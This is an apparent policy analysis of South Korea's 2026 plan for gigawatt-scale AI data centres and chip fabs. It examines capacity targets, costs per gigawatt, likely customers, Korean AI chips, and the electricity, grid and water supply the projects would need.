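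South Korea had 2.57 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, mostly for ordinary servers and cloud services. The plan's targets are 8.4 gigawatts by the end of 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. The three companies' shares add up to exactly these figures without the existing capacity, so the 18.4 gigawatts would be almost entirely new construction, although Samil PwC lists 2.57, 8.4 and 18.4 as successive national totals. If the existing centres stay open, the country would have about 21 gigawatts in 2035, eight times as much as in 2026. To meet the 2029 target, the companies would have to open 2.8 gigawatts a year from 2027, more than the country's total capacity in 2026.

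Their own schedules already fall short of that. According to *Future Survival at Stake… GS Holdings Joins Naver in All-Out Effort* (Han, 2026), GS planned in June to finish 1.2 gigawatts by 2028 and all 2.4 by 2029. By the ground-breaking in November, both dates were a year later. Naver has set a date for only 200 megawatts, in 2028, and treats the full gigawatt as a long-term goal. So even if SK finished all 5 gigawatts on time, the three companies would have 6.4 gigawatts at the end of 2029.

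The likely figure is much lower. GS's first 1.2 gigawatts, Naver's 200 megawatts and the 100 megawatts that SK is building in Ulsan add up to 1.5 gigawatts, or 2.4 if SK completes its planned expansion in Ulsan by then. Samil PwC's map shows SK's other sites in Gangwon, Daegu and North Gyeongsang, the southwest and the central region. Its SK entries total 7 gigawatts, not 5, so the locations were evidently not settled in July.

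### Computing load or total power

A data centre's size in megawatts can refer to its computing load, which is the power that processors, memory and network equipment draw, or to its total load, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. If cooling and losses add 20 to 30% to the computing load, 18.4 gigawatts of computing would require 22 to 24 gigawatts of supply, while a total load of 18.4 gigawatts would leave 14 to 15 gigawatts for computing.

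The government doesn't seem to have said which it means. Samil PwC labels the figures "total power capacity", but it compiled them partly from press reports. GS's data-centre subsidiary calls its own numbers planning values and doesn't define them as either, according to Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026).

The power figure for the Ulsan centre looks like computing load, based on the number of GPUs planned there. IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea's largest AI data center* gives the centre 60,000 GPUs and 103 megawatts. Asia Business Daily's *The World Is Now in a Data Center "War"* puts the consumption of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at more than 120 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, Ulsan's GPUs would use nearly all of the 103 megawatts.

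Naver plans about 100,000 GPUs and 200 megawatts in Sejong, according to Telecompaper's *Naver, Brookfield and Nvidia expand GAK Sejong AI factory to 200 MW*. The same calculation leaves about 33 megawatts for cooling and other uses, so the 200 megawatts looks more like total power. This is only a rough test, because Naver will also use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, which may draw more power, and SK's centre may not use Blackwell at all. But the national target could well combine figures that measure different things.

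The planned data centres are very large by Korean standards. SK Broadband's Gasan centre, which Asia Business Daily's *Increasing Number of Data Centers... Soaring Electricity Consumption* describes as the largest urban data centre in Seoul, has a computing load of 46 megawatts. The Donghae campus would be about 50 times as large.

### What a gigawatt costs

The first phase's 550 trillion won for 8.4 gigawatts works out to about 65 trillion won per gigawatt, or $42 billion at the exchange rate of late June. Most of that pays for equipment inside the halls. GS's budget gives the clearest breakdown. *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"* (장, 2026) reports that the facilities for all 2.4 gigawatts will cost 30 trillion won, and that GPUs, memory and other equipment could raise the total to 120 trillion. The buildings, with their power and cooling systems, would then make up a quarter of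 the cost.

The buildings differ a lot from older data centres because a Blackwell rack draws more than ten times as much power as a conventional one. It needs heavier electrical equipment, and air alone can't easily carry away the heat. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, is building a smaller centre in Gumi that will cool its GPUs with liquid and its ordinary storage and network equipment with air, according to *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (Nam, 2026). GS may eventually use seawater for cooling in Donghae, but it has not announced a design.

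The table compares the plan with individual projects. The American project is Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. *韓, AIDC 체급 키웠다...기가와트급 글로벌 경쟁 '첫발'* (이, 2026) gives its cost as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts.

| Project | Trillion won | Gigawatts | Trillion won per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of the Korean plan | 550 | 8.4 | 65 |
| SK in Ulsan, first stage | 7 | 0.1 | 70 |
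| Naver in Sejong, if $10 billion covers it | 14.6 | 0.2 | 73 |
| GS in Donghae, with GPUs and memory | Up to 120 | 2.4 | Up to 50 |
| GS in Donghae, facilities only | 30 | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Samsung SDS in Gumi | 0.43 | 0.06 | 7 |
| Stargate, United States | 732 | 10 | 73 |

The Gumi budget plainly leaves out most of the GPUs. The other projects support the government's figure fairly well. If GS spends the full 120 trillion won, SK and Naver would have 430 trillion won for their 6 gigawatts. That is about 72 trillion won per gigawatt, close to the figures for Ulsan and Sejong.

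In June, the Korean plan looked about 15% cheaper than Stargate in dollars, mostly because the won was weak. At the exchange rate used in September in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (Lee, 2026), 65 trillion won per gigawatt is nearly $49 billion, almost the same as Stargate's $50 billion. Similar costs are to be expected, since processors make up most of the cost and Korean buyers get them from the same suppliers.

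Companies usually write off AI processors over about five or six years. Those installed in 2029 would be due for replacement around 2035, when the second phase ends. Neither the 550 trillion won figure nor the 1,000 trillion won figure clearly includes the cost of replacements.

### Why the second phase looks cheaper

If the total is 1,000 trillion won, 450 trillion is left for the second phase's 10 gigawatts. That is 45 trillion won per gigawatt (about $29 billion at June's exchange rate), nearly a third less than in the first phase.

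Most of the difference probably comes from rounding. The government said "more than" 1,000 trillion won, and Samil PwC lists 1,000 trillion for SK's data centres alone, or about 67 trillion per gigawatt for SK's 15 gigawatts. GS would add as much as 120 trillion and Naver's one gigawatt about 70 trillion, bringing the full programme to roughly 1,190 trillion.

On the same assumptions, SK's first 5 gigawatts cost 360 trillion won and its next 10 cost 640 trillion. The cost per gigawatt falls from 72 trillion won to 64 trillion, or about 11%. Reusing land, buildings and grid connections at existing sites could explain this saving. A fall in memory prices would reduce the cost further, though SK would earn that much less from selling chips.

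### The named projects and their customers

The table includes centres outside the 8.4-gigawatt programme, because they compete for many of the same customers.

| Site | Owner | Size | Customer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulsan | SK Telecom, with Amazon | 100 MW, then 1 GW | Amazon | Under construction; opening second half of 2027 |
| Donghae | GS | 1.2 GW, then 2.4 GW | None named | Construction began 28 November; first 100 MW due 2028 |
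| Sejong | Naver | 55 MW, 200 MW, then 1 GW | Naver and its cloud customers | First 55 MW due first half of 2027 |
| SK's other sites | SK | About 4 GW in the first phase | Talks with Amazon and Anthropic | No construction dates known |
| Southwest, probably Jangseong | SK and OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI | Still in talks |
| Gumi* | Samsung SDS | 60 MW, expandable to 120 MW | Samsung companies and others | Construction began in November; due end of 2028 |
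| National AI Computing Center, Haenam* | Consortium including Samsung SDS | 15,000 AI chips | Korean AI developers (inferred) | Due 2028 |
| Busan* | Microsoft | Not stated | Microsoft | Planned |

\* Outside the three companies' 8.4 gigawatts.

Ulsan has the firmest customer in Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, which is building the centre with SK Telecom. The opening date of late 2027 matches an earlier schedule that put the first 40 megawatts in November 2027 and the full 100 in February 2029. Chey Tae-won said in September that the site had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts". *최태원 "울산 AI데이터센터 900MW 확대 상당히 진척…곧 발표 가능"* (김, 2026) shows that he meant a planned addition that SK had yet to announce.

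GS, by contrast, started building before it had a customer. Voltgrid News found no tenant, GPU supplier or financial partner named in the four Korean news reports it drew on. At the ground-breaking, President Lee said the centre could help attract early investment from global companies, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). The first phase consists of 700 megawatts in the Bukpyeong industrial complex and 500 megawatts on additional land.

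Donghae also shows that permits can come quickly. GS signed an agreement with the province and the city in July, completed the grid assessment within three months and received the building permit for the first 100 megawatts in October. The new data-centre act, which the National Assembly passed in May, could not have helped much by then. It combines permits, sets time limits for decisions and eases grid assessments outside the capital region. But the draft rules of 20 November exempt only centres of up to 50 megawatts from the assessment, so even GS's first block would be too large to qualify.

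Naver has expanded its plans the most since June. It had intended to install 55 megawatts at its existing Sejong data centre and later increase that to 200. In July it secured $10 billion from Nvidia and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield, and committed to installing the full 200 megawatts. It wants to use the capacity for its own AI services and to sell computing and operating expertise abroad, including in Southeast Asia.

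Naver announced that investment at the San Francisco AI Summit on 24 July, where President Lee met the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. SK Telecom reached three agreements there. Nvidia is to give it priority supply of Vera Rubin systems for up to 2 gigawatts. Anthropic will pursue investment and cooperation in a gigawatt-scale Korean project. Amazon will extend its partnership beyond Ulsan to other Korean sites, also on a gigawatt scale. *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the president's policy chief described the results as agreements to "pursue joint projects", which is a much weaker commitment than a lease.

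Adding up the figures from the three agreements could also count some data halls more than once, because Nvidia's 2 gigawatts are a supply of processors that Amazon or Anthropic could end up using.

OpenAI's experience shows how long it can take to get from an agreement to a building. Samsung and SK joined its Stargate programme in October 2025. By March 2026 SK had nearly settled on a site in Jangseong, next to Gwangju (박 (2026), in *[단독] SK-오픈AI 합작 데이터센터 부지 '광주 첨단지구' 유력*). In September the head of OpenAI Korea, Kim Kyung-hoon, said in an interview that the project was taking longer than expected because the data centre OpenAI now needed was somewhat different from the one it had imagined a year earlier (안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]*). The talks were still going on in November, according to the business site Newsway, which also reported Microsoft's plans for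 Busan.

The National AI Computing Center is the main public project. A consortium that includes Samsung SDS is to build it in Haenam, on the southwestern coast, for about 2.5 trillion won. In February the provincial government still put the cost at 2 trillion won in Smart City Korea's *Establishment of a performance-based mid- to long-term master plan* (2026). The science ministry planned to begin construction in the second half of 2026.

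### Who would use 8.4 gigawatts

A rough estimate of the revenue the centres need indicates how much demand the plan assumes. Suppose that a quarter of the 65 trillion won per gigawatt pays for facilities that last 20 years, the rest pays for equipment that lasts five, and investors want a 10% annual return. The owner then has to earn about 15 trillion won a year from each gigawatt, on top of the cost of electricity and staff. For 8.4 gigawatts, that is 125 trillion won a year, about 5% of South Korea's 2024 GDP, or about 2.5 million won per person.

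Korean users are very unlikely to pay that much by 2029 or soon after, although there is real demand at home. KT's cloud subsidiary took all 60 megawatts of a new data centre in Ansan, according to Voltgrid News, and Samsung SDS is building in Gumi largely for Samsung's own companies. But these projects are tiny compared with the plan. Ansan is also near Seoul, where most of Korea's AI infrastructure already is, while the new centres are to be built elsewhere.

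Public demand would not fill the data centres either. The government wants the country to have 260,000 advanced GPUs by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily. At the 2 kilowatts per GPU implied by Naver's plan, those GPUs would need about half a gigawatt, or 6% of the first phase. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said companies were discussing investments that would exceed the target, but even three times as many GPUs would leave most of the first phase empty.

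The best-known source of public demand is "AI for All", a free service based on Korean AI models that the government planned to launch at the end of 2026. Lee told the San Francisco summit that it would involve all 50 million citizens and be "a new engine for demand". How much computing it needs depends on how people use it. If everyone sent 20 short questions a day and each answer took 0.3 watt-hours, a typical figure for a chatbot, the service would draw an average of 12.5 megawatts. Naver's first 55 megawatts could handle that, even at busy times. If everyone instead had an AI agent that worked on longer tasks and used a hundred times as much, the average would be 1.25 gigawatts. The ministry describes the service as giving every citizen an agent, but at 15 trillion won per gigawatt, that much computing would cost the state almost 19 trillion won a year.

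Korean industry could become a larger user if factories and robots come to depend on AI, but most of that demand does not exist yet. The first phase therefore depends mainly on foreign companies, whose demand for computing was very strong in 2026. In July, Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its investment plan for the year to as much as $205 billion, and its finance chief said supply was still limited. Kim Kyung-hoon said OpenAI was talking to several Korean infrastructure companies about running its models in South Korea so that Korean customers' requests would not have to leave the country.

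But these companies can build in many countries, and most of the computing can run far from the user, so South Korea has to offer them something better, such as a quicker power connection or better access to scarce memory. The memory shortage gives SK an unusual advantage because it can offer customers both chips and data centres to put them in. That advantage will fade if the shortage ends before the data centres open.

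Nvidia is investing in Naver, which will fill its data centre with Nvidia's GPUs. The investment shows that Nvidia expects the business to grow, but it isn't evidence of demand, because it doesn't provide any users who will pay for the computing. Chey raised the same problem at the Ulsan Forum in September: "I am worried if we make huge investments, but there is not much return."

### What an empty hall would cost

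As with the fabs, an owner can limit its losses by building in stages and buying the processors only after signing a customer. GS's first phase will cost 15 trillion won without GPUs and memory, and up to 60 trillion with them. The first 100 megawatts would cost about 1.25 trillion won at the average rate, and probably somewhat more because the first block would include some costs for the whole site. GS can stop after that block if no customer appears.

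The type of contract matters as much as the timing. Some tenants rent the hall and bring their own processors, while others rent computing by the hour and leave the owner to buy the machines. On the assumptions above, GS would need about 1.8 trillion won a year from the first kind of tenant to cover the cost of its 1.2 gigawatts. If it bought all the equipment itself, it would need nearly 14 trillion won a year, mostly to recover the cost of that equipment within five years, before newer processors made it less valuable. Unused capacity would therefore lose GS much more money if it had bought the processors.

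For this reason, the capacity for which a named customer has signed a long contract is a better measure of how much computing South Korea will have than the gigawatts under construction. In late 2026, only the first 100 megawatts in Ulsan, about 1% of the first phase, clearly had such a contract. Similarly, Lee Jae-won, an analyst at Yuanta Securities Korea, expected share prices to depend more on construction, power, board approvals and visible demand than on the size of the announced investment (quoted in Park, 2026, *Government Launches AI Mega-Project… "Expanding Beyond Semiconductors to Power and Robotics"*).

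### Korean AI chips

The government wants the new centres to use Korean processors as well as Korean memory. Two South Korean start-ups, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, design neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips specialised for AI calculations. An NPU can do fewer kinds of work than a GPU, but a well-designed one can do more AI work with the same electricity.

The policy concentrates on inference, or running finished models, where an NPU handles a narrower range of tasks than in training. 한 reports that the data centres are meant to test Korean chips, cloud software and cooling systems, and then to serve as a reference for selling them abroad. Bae describes "broad support" for Korean chips in the inference market. Neither mentions a quota, so this seems to be a preference backed by subsidies and test sites rather than a requirement.

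Processors are the largest cost in a data centre, and most of that money now goes to Nvidia. A successful Korean NPU could keep some of it in the country, give Korean buyers a stronger position when they negotiate prices, and protect them if Nvidia's chips ran short or the United States restricted exports. The chip designers would mainly gain a large customer whose results they could show to other buyers. A start-up has trouble selling to big data centres until it has already supplied one.

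The cost of computing depends on how much work the chips do per watt, because the power supply limits how many chips a hall can hold. On the same assumptions as before, a gigawatt costs about 1.9 trillion won a year for facilities and 13 trillion for equipment. If a hall full of Korean NPUs did 70% as much work as one full of Nvidia GPUs, the equipment would have to be about 34% cheaper for the computing to cost the same. At 50%, it would have to be 57% cheaper. A hall of slower chips may still do as much work if each chip uses less electricity, because the owner can install more of them.

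Published results from large data centres are too scarce to show how the Korean chips compare with competing chips. However well they perform, using them adds software costs. Developers have written AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA system for many years, so someone has to adapt and test each model before it runs well on a different chip. This work could quickly pay for itself for one model that serves millions of people, such as a national chatbot, but it is much harder to justify in a cloud centre where hundreds of customers run their own programs.

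Most of the largest projects have already chosen their suppliers. SK Telecom wants Vera Rubin systems for up to 2 gigawatts, Naver plans 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, and foreign tenants will usually choose their own hardware. The government has more influence over AI for All and the National AI Computing Center. If the centre in Haenam filled all 15,000 places with NPUs that each drew as much power as one of Naver's GPUs, they would use about 30 megawatts, less than 0.4% of the first phase. That would be a valuable first order for a start-up, but it would hardly reduce the plan's dependence on Nvidia.

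The government could gain more influence by paying for part of the private centres. In June the science ministry was considering financial support for AI data centres in the 2027 budget, according to Han, and it could reserve some of the money for halls that install Korean chips. Requiring Korean chips throughout a centre would be risky while GS and SK are still looking for tenants, because a foreign company that wants Nvidia's processors can rent space in another country. Setting aside a small part of each centre for NPUs would give the chips' designers customers and leave the rest open to any tenant.

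## Supplying the electricity and water

The government expects the Three Mega Projects to need about 38 gigawatts of new electricity supply and use about 260 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, as 이 (2026) reported in *메가프로젝트 전력수요 38GW 더 는다…김성환 “전력은 국가 안보자산*. South Korea consumed about 550 TWh in 2024, so the plan would raise national consumption by nearly half. The four southwestern fabs need 650,000 tons of water a day, more than the city of Gwangju uses. Gwangju wants power and water at the site by 2028, but as of early December 2026 the government had not decided which new power plants to build.

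### Where the 38 gigawatts come from

The data centres are the largest part of the electricity demand. If all 18.4 gigawatts ran at full power all year, they would use 161 TWh. They will use less, because demand for computing varies and owners keep some machines in reserve. At an average of 60% of full power, they would use about 97 TWh a year.

The government assumes that the four southwestern fabs will need 6.3 gigawatts, according to Nam (2026) in *Gov't rush on new nuclear power plants for chip cluster unrealistic*. Together, these fabs and the data centres would need 24.7 gigawatts, the same total that 이 (2026) gave at the start of July in *12차 전기본 막바지…추가 원전 기대에 두산에너빌리티 '주목'*. By August the government's total had risen to 38.4 gigawatts. The extra 13.7 gigawatts are probably mostly for Yongin. In December 2025 the climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-hwan, said that Samsung and SK Hynix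 would need as much power there as 15 nuclear reactors produce, or roughly 15 gigawatts.

| Load | Gigawatts | TWh a year at full power | TWh a year at likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 18.4 | 161 | 97 (at 60%) |
| Four southwestern fabs | 6.3 | 55 | 50 (at 90%) |
| Remainder, probably mostly Yongin | 13.7 | 120 | 108 (at 90%) |
| Total | 38.4 | 336 | About 255 |

The last column is close to the official 260 TWh, so the government probably made similar assumptions. Jeong Yong-hoon's higher estimate, 58% of the country's 2025 electricity generation, is close to the full-power column.

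National electricity demand reached 97.1 gigawatts in August 2024, a record at the time. If every new plant drew its maximum at the same moment, the peak would rise by about 40%.

These figures depend heavily on what the companies told the government. Climate Media Hub, a civic group, complained that the ministry had not published its model or data even for an earlier forecast in April, according to *이재명정부의 전기본…'졸속'에 '속도전' '일방적 자료'* (정, 2026). Choi In-seon, a director of the company H Energy, wanted to know what the forecasters had assumed about the efficiency of future AI chips. The figures could also be too low. If the 18.4 gigawatts cover only the computing equipment, cooling and losses could add nearly as much load as the southwestern fabs.

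### What the national electricity plan includes

Every two years the government plans the country's power supply for the next 15 years. The 11th plan dates from February 2025, 16 months before the investment announcement. The 12th, for 2026 to 2040, was still unfinished in early December 2026.

The committee preparing it forecast in April that AI data centres would draw at most 4.0 gigawatts in 2040. In August, after the Three Mega Projects were announced, it raised this maximum to 11.9 gigawatts. It also raised its forecast of national peak demand in 2040 by as much as 26.8 gigawatts, to 165, according to 이 (2026), in *메가프로젝트發 전력수요 급증…2040년 최대전력 165GW까지 높인다*. The new forecast of annual consumption is 847 to 885 TWh, about 190 TWh more than in April, according to the Segye Ilbo (2026) editorial *메가 프로젝트로 전력 수요 급증, 원전 신설 필요*.

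Even the August forecast left out about a third of the data-centre target, though critics still found the forecast too high. Some of the gap could be because data centres rarely all peak at once, but the committee said it had counted only demand backed by concrete plans.

The minister now seems to agree with them. On 26 October he told the National Assembly that the companies' estimates in June had been very optimistic and that less of the demand was firm than he had expected. He said it would be difficult to include all the "vague demand" in the plan (송, 2026, *기후장관, AIDC 전력전망치 축소 시사…'12차 전기본 연말∼내년초 보고'*). The 12th plan will therefore probably include the data centres that now look likely to be built and leave out many of the others.

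That is reasonable, given that GS has started building without a named customer. But a data centre can be built faster than the power line that feeds it. If SK signed several large tenants in 2027, the next regular plan would come about a year later, and the lines years after that. If planners overestimate demand, however, electricity users would pay for plants that nobody needs. One option is to prepare sites and permits for the larger forecast but order equipment only when customers sign, much as SK Hynix adds cleanrooms in stages.

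The government originally planned to finish its draft in October, but Kim told the Assembly in the same hearing that he would present the plan in late December or early January, after a public deliberation on nuclear power.

### Solar, wind and storage

Bae reported in June that the southwest would rely heavily on renewable energy and nuclear power. The region is sunny and has a long, windy coast, and presidential secretary Kim Woo-chang rejected doubts about its electricity supply within days of the announcement (The Korea Times' *Presidential official refutes electricity supply concerns over Honam chip cluster plan* (2026)).

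But producing the fabs' 50 TWh a year would take about 38 gigawatts of solar panels or 17 gigawatts of offshore wind turbines, because Korean solar farms produce about 15% of their rated output on average and offshore wind farms might produce a third. The whole country had roughly 30 gigawatts of solar and well under one gigawatt of offshore wind in 2025. Solar farms can be built within a year or two of getting a permit and a grid connection. Offshore wind takes much longer because developers need surveys, agreements with fishing communities, ports and undersea cables.

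A fab also can't slow down when clouds reduce solar output. Wafers spend months in production, and pumps, furnaces and cleanroom fans have to run the whole time. If the power fails, dust settles, temperatures drift and the machines can ruin the wafers they are processing. A power cut of about half an hour at Samsung's Pyeongtaek fab in March 2018 cost an estimated 50 billion won. Planned pauses would avoid ruining wafers but leave equipment worth well over 100 trillion won idle.

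To supply 6.3 gigawatts for 14 hours without sun, batteries would have to store 88 gigawatt-hours. At $150 per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price for a large installation, that would cost about 20 trillion won, or 2.5% of the budget for the fabs. Getting through three dark, calm days would take 454 gigawatt-hours and cost about 105 trillion won. Batteries are therefore an affordable way to store solar power for the night, but the fabs would still need another source during longer stretches of dark, calm weather.

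Data centres are a little more flexible in when they use electricity. An owner could pause the training of an AI model for a few hours, though not a chatbot that people are using. But few owners will want to leave such expensive processors idle.

### The Hanbit nuclear plant

The nearest large source of steady power is Hanbit, a six-reactor plant in Yeonggwang, on the coast northwest of Gwangju. It can generate about 6 gigawatts, slightly less than the four fabs would draw. In early July one reactor was down for maintenance and the other five were producing 5.16 gigawatts.

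Most of that already has users. According to Nam, the climate ministry estimates that the region has 3 to 5 gigawatts to spare after existing demand and concludes that about two more large reactors would cover the shortfall. But the fabs won't all open at once. Each needs about 1.6 gigawatts on average, so the existing surplus could supply the first two and perhaps a third. SK's planned one-gigawatt data centre in the southwest would compete for the same power. On these figures, generating capacity would run short only for the later fabs, and the first one depends more on getting a power line built.

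But Hanbit's surplus may not last. The original 40-year licences of its two oldest reactors, about 0.95 gigawatts each, were due to run out in December 2025 and September 2026, so both need extensions to keep running. The pools that hold the plant's used fuel were more than 85% full in March 2026, and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the operator, expects them to fill up by 2030. It began designing another storage facility in 2023, but local opposition delayed the project, and public consultation started only in late June. If the plant runs out of space for used fuel, its reactors will eventually have to stop, possibly just as the first southwestern fab is supposed to open.

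### The dispute over new reactors

In early July Kim Sung-hwan said that Hanbit and the Saeul plant in Ulsan could each take two more reactors. He had concluded that renewables alone could hardly give chip plants the steady electricity they need. A Samsung executive had also called for more nuclear power (Wang 2026, *Samsung exec calls for nuclear expansion to support Gwangju fab plan*).

Four reactors of the usual 1.4 gigawatts each would produce about 44 TWh a year, a sixth of what the Three Mega Projects need. Nam says reactors normally take about 15 years to build, which would mean completion in 2041. Kim thought seven years might be possible with a suitable site, which would mean 2033, but that looks optimistic. The 11th plan, from early 2025, scheduled its own two new large reactors for 2037 and 2038, and a reactor has to pass an environmental assessment and gain local support before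 construction starts. Opponents from Gwangju and South Jeolla were already rallying against new reactors at Hanbit on 6 July.

In September the government opened a three-month public deliberation on nuclear power's role in the 12th plan. Segye Ilbo reported in October that the organisers had decided to ask a panel of citizens for the lowest and highest share of the country's electricity that should come from nuclear power, rather than for a yes or no.

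The deliberation soon stalled over whether to look ahead to 2040 or 2050. 한겨레21, a weekly magazine, attributed the dispute to reactors taking longer to build than the megaprojects. A reactor ordered in 2027 might supply no electricity before 2040 but could run throughout the following decade, so the end date can largely determine whether new reactors look useful.

On 23 November the experts who favoured expansion suspended their participation. Two days later the organisers replaced the first public debate with a briefing of about three hours, in which neutral experts described both sides' positions to a partly empty hall (Hankyoreh). On 8 December the experts who had withdrawn decided to return, in time for the citizens' panel on 11 to 13 December (Segye Ilbo). If the panel prefers a low maximum share, the minister will find it hard to add all four reactors to a plan he has promised within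 weeks.

The government also wants to build a small modular reactor, a compact design whose parts could be made in factories, in Gijang on the edge of Busan. 한겨레21's *검증 필요한 SMR을 17만5천 인구밀집 지역에 짓겠다고?* (2026) objects that this would be a demonstration unit in a district of 175,000 people, and that officials skipped much of the discussion and testing such a design needs. Because the reactor is unproven, scheduling a fab's opening around it would be risky.

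### Gas, and coal in reserve

Gas plants are the easiest way to fill a gap in the electricity supply. They can run in any weather, and a company can usually build one in three or four years if it can get the turbines. Kim said on 18 August that some growth in gas-fired generation was unavoidable.

Two days later, a bill to help coal workers and regions where coal plants close gave supporters of a faster move away from fossil fuels another reason for concern, because it would also let the state keep some of those plants as a "security" reserve. The government has promised to end coal power by 2040. An official of the campaign group Solutions for Our Climate said that new large plants and old coal plants in reserve would reverse the energy transition (정, 2026, *가스발전 늘리고, 석탄 유지하고⋯기후부 맞나*). The group also pointed to the grid and market bottlenecks that hold back renewables.

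If gas supplied all of the southwestern fabs' electricity, it would release about 20 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 3% of South Korea's current emissions. It would also make the fabs depend on imported fuel. Samsung and SK Hynix have promised to use only renewable electricity by 2050, and neither gas nor nuclear power counts toward that promise.

A gas plant that runs only in weeks with little sun or wind would do much less damage, though each unit of its electricity would cost more. This is probably the best use of new gas plants, but it requires the government to pay owners for keeping them available. Jeong Taek-jung, chair of the Korea RE100 Council, a group that promotes corporate use of renewables, wants the government to change the electricity market so that battery owners and customers who reduce their demand can earn money too.

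### Getting power to Yongin

Most of South Korea's large nuclear and coal plants are on the coasts, while the largest concentration of electricity users is around Seoul. Power lines have limited capacity, and operators leave part of it free in case another line fails. When the rest is in use, coastal plants have to reduce their output even if Seoul needs the electricity.

Data centres near power plants in the east can use electricity that the lines to Seoul have no room for, which partly explains the location of the new centres. On Samil PwC's map, 7.4 of the 10.4 gigawatts are in the eastern half of the country, in Gangwon, Daegu and North Gyeongsang, and Ulsan. GS is building the first part of its Donghae centre in the Bukpyeong industrial complex, where it already owns a coal plant of about 1.2 gigawatts.

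Yongin is much harder to supply. A committee from Miryang and Cheongdo that opposes transmission towers says the government is pushing through 3,800 kilometres of very-high-voltage lines across 54 localities near the west coast to power the national chip complex in Yongin. Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the state-controlled utility, chose Miryang in 2001 for an earlier line from the Shin Kori nuclear plant, and in 2005 residents began demanding that it scrap the project. Two residents killed themselves during the protests, and more than 20 people were injured when the authorities cleared a sit-in in 2014.

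The government plans to put some of Yongin's cables underground. Neighbours object less to buried cables, but these usually cost several times as much as overhead lines, and faults take longer to find and repair. Burying cables also helps only along the buried stretch, and the power still has to cross the country from a coast or a new plant.

Yoo Hoi-jun, an electrical engineer at KAIST, argues for building fabs away from the capital, where they compete with millions of residents for electricity (Lee 2026, *Labor, infrastructure remain hurdles for Korea's AI megaprojects*). In a shortage, he expects politicians to side with the voters, even if factories have to close temporarily. This is a better argument for the southwest than the claim that the region has plenty of power, because it would hold even if both regions needed new power plants.

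The two chip regions also compete for the same electricity. At the Assembly's audit in October, lawmakers from the ruling party argued that the southwest had so much power that it sent the surplus to the capital region. If the fabs in Gwangju use that surplus, it can't also go to Yongin. Segye Ilbo expects in its editorial that the new demand in the southwest will affect the "energy highway", the government's project for undersea cables up the west coast to the capital region. The cables could still carry solar power north at noon, but Yongin would need more power from other sources at night.

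### Who builds the lines

KEPCO is in a weak position to pay for this. It had operating losses of about 43 trillion won from 2021 to 2023, when it sold electricity for less than it cost to supply, and had debts of about 205 trillion won at the end of 2024. It has since returned to profit, but in 2025 it estimated that new transmission works up to 2038 would cost 72.8 trillion won. That estimate predates the June plan, which added to electricity demand.

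That sum comes to about 9.5 won per kilowatt-hour before interest if it is spread over 14 years and all the electricity Koreans use. Large industrial customers pay around 180 won, so the increase for them would be about 5%. At the same price, the megaprojects' 260 TWh would bring in about 47 trillion won a year, which could pay for many lines. But KEPCO has to borrow before it receives that revenue, and if the fabs and data centres come late, its existing customers carry the cost in the meantime.

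On 20 August the National Assembly amended three laws to let private companies help build the national grid. This should bring in more money and construction crews, but lines will still have to cross just as many towns. The committee from Miryang and Cheongdo wants the Assembly to repeal the laws, which it says give companies too much power. Private builders will expect a return, so the change spreads KEPCO's costs over time more than it removes them.

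### Water for the southwestern fabs

A fab rinses its wafers between steps with ultrapure water, which it makes by filtering nearly all impurities out of ordinary water. The government assumes each new fab will need 150,000 to 200,000 tons of water a day. On 30 June, the day after the announcement, the climate ministry published a plan to find 650,000 tons for the southwestern cluster, as Nam (2026) reported in *Drought risk missing in water supply plan for new chip cluster*.

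| Dam | Tons a day | Source of the water |
|---|---|---|
| Dongbok | 300,000 | More storage behind a higher dam |
| Jangheung | 100,000 | Existing surplus |
| Juam | 50,000 | Existing surplus |
| Boseong River | 100,000 | Water that now generates electricity |
| Naju | 100,000 | Water that now goes to farms |

Only 150,000 tons of this are spare today, about enough for one fab. The total is also tight. Four fabs would use between 600,000 and 800,000 tons, and the ministry's 650,000 is meant to cover suppliers in the complex as well, according to *정부, ‘호남 반도체 산단’ 용수 확보 세부방안 공개…“동복댐 30만톤·장흥댐 10만톤 등 확보* (김, 2026). The tens of thousands of workers and family members who may move to the area will also need water. The ministry says it could find another 410,000 tons a day in an emergency, for a total of 1.06 million.

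Dongbok Dam, which matters most, stands in Hwasun County but belongs to the city of Gwangju. Nam reports that in July the central government was considering nationalising the dam to raise it sooner. A transfer would put one owner in charge of the construction and the water. Gwangju would also lose control of a drinking-water reservoir, which would make a written rule for dry years more important. It is unclear whether the government had decided on the transfer by December.

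Yongin needs even more water, 1.5 million tons a day. The government plans to bring 1.07 million tons of that from the Soyanggang and Chungju dams, the Hwacheon hydropower dam and treated sewage. 권 (2026) reports in *반도체는 전력만 있으면 끝?"…삼성·SK, 이번엔 '물 215만톤'이 과제* that the government has moved up the first 310,000 tons from January 2031 to May 2029. The change was necessary because Samsung wants to open its first Yongin fab in October 2029.

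### Drought

Two days before the announcement, President Lee wrote that the southwest had as much water as other regions but that governments had managed the region as farming country for decades (Electronic Times). Kim Sung-hwan said seven dams in the Yeongsan and Seomjin river basins stored about 1.5 billion tons of water and could supply 3.37 million tons a day (김, 2026, *'호남 반도체 물 부족' 논란에⋯기후장관 "하루 100만톤 확보 가능*). The fabs would use about a fifth of that daily supply.

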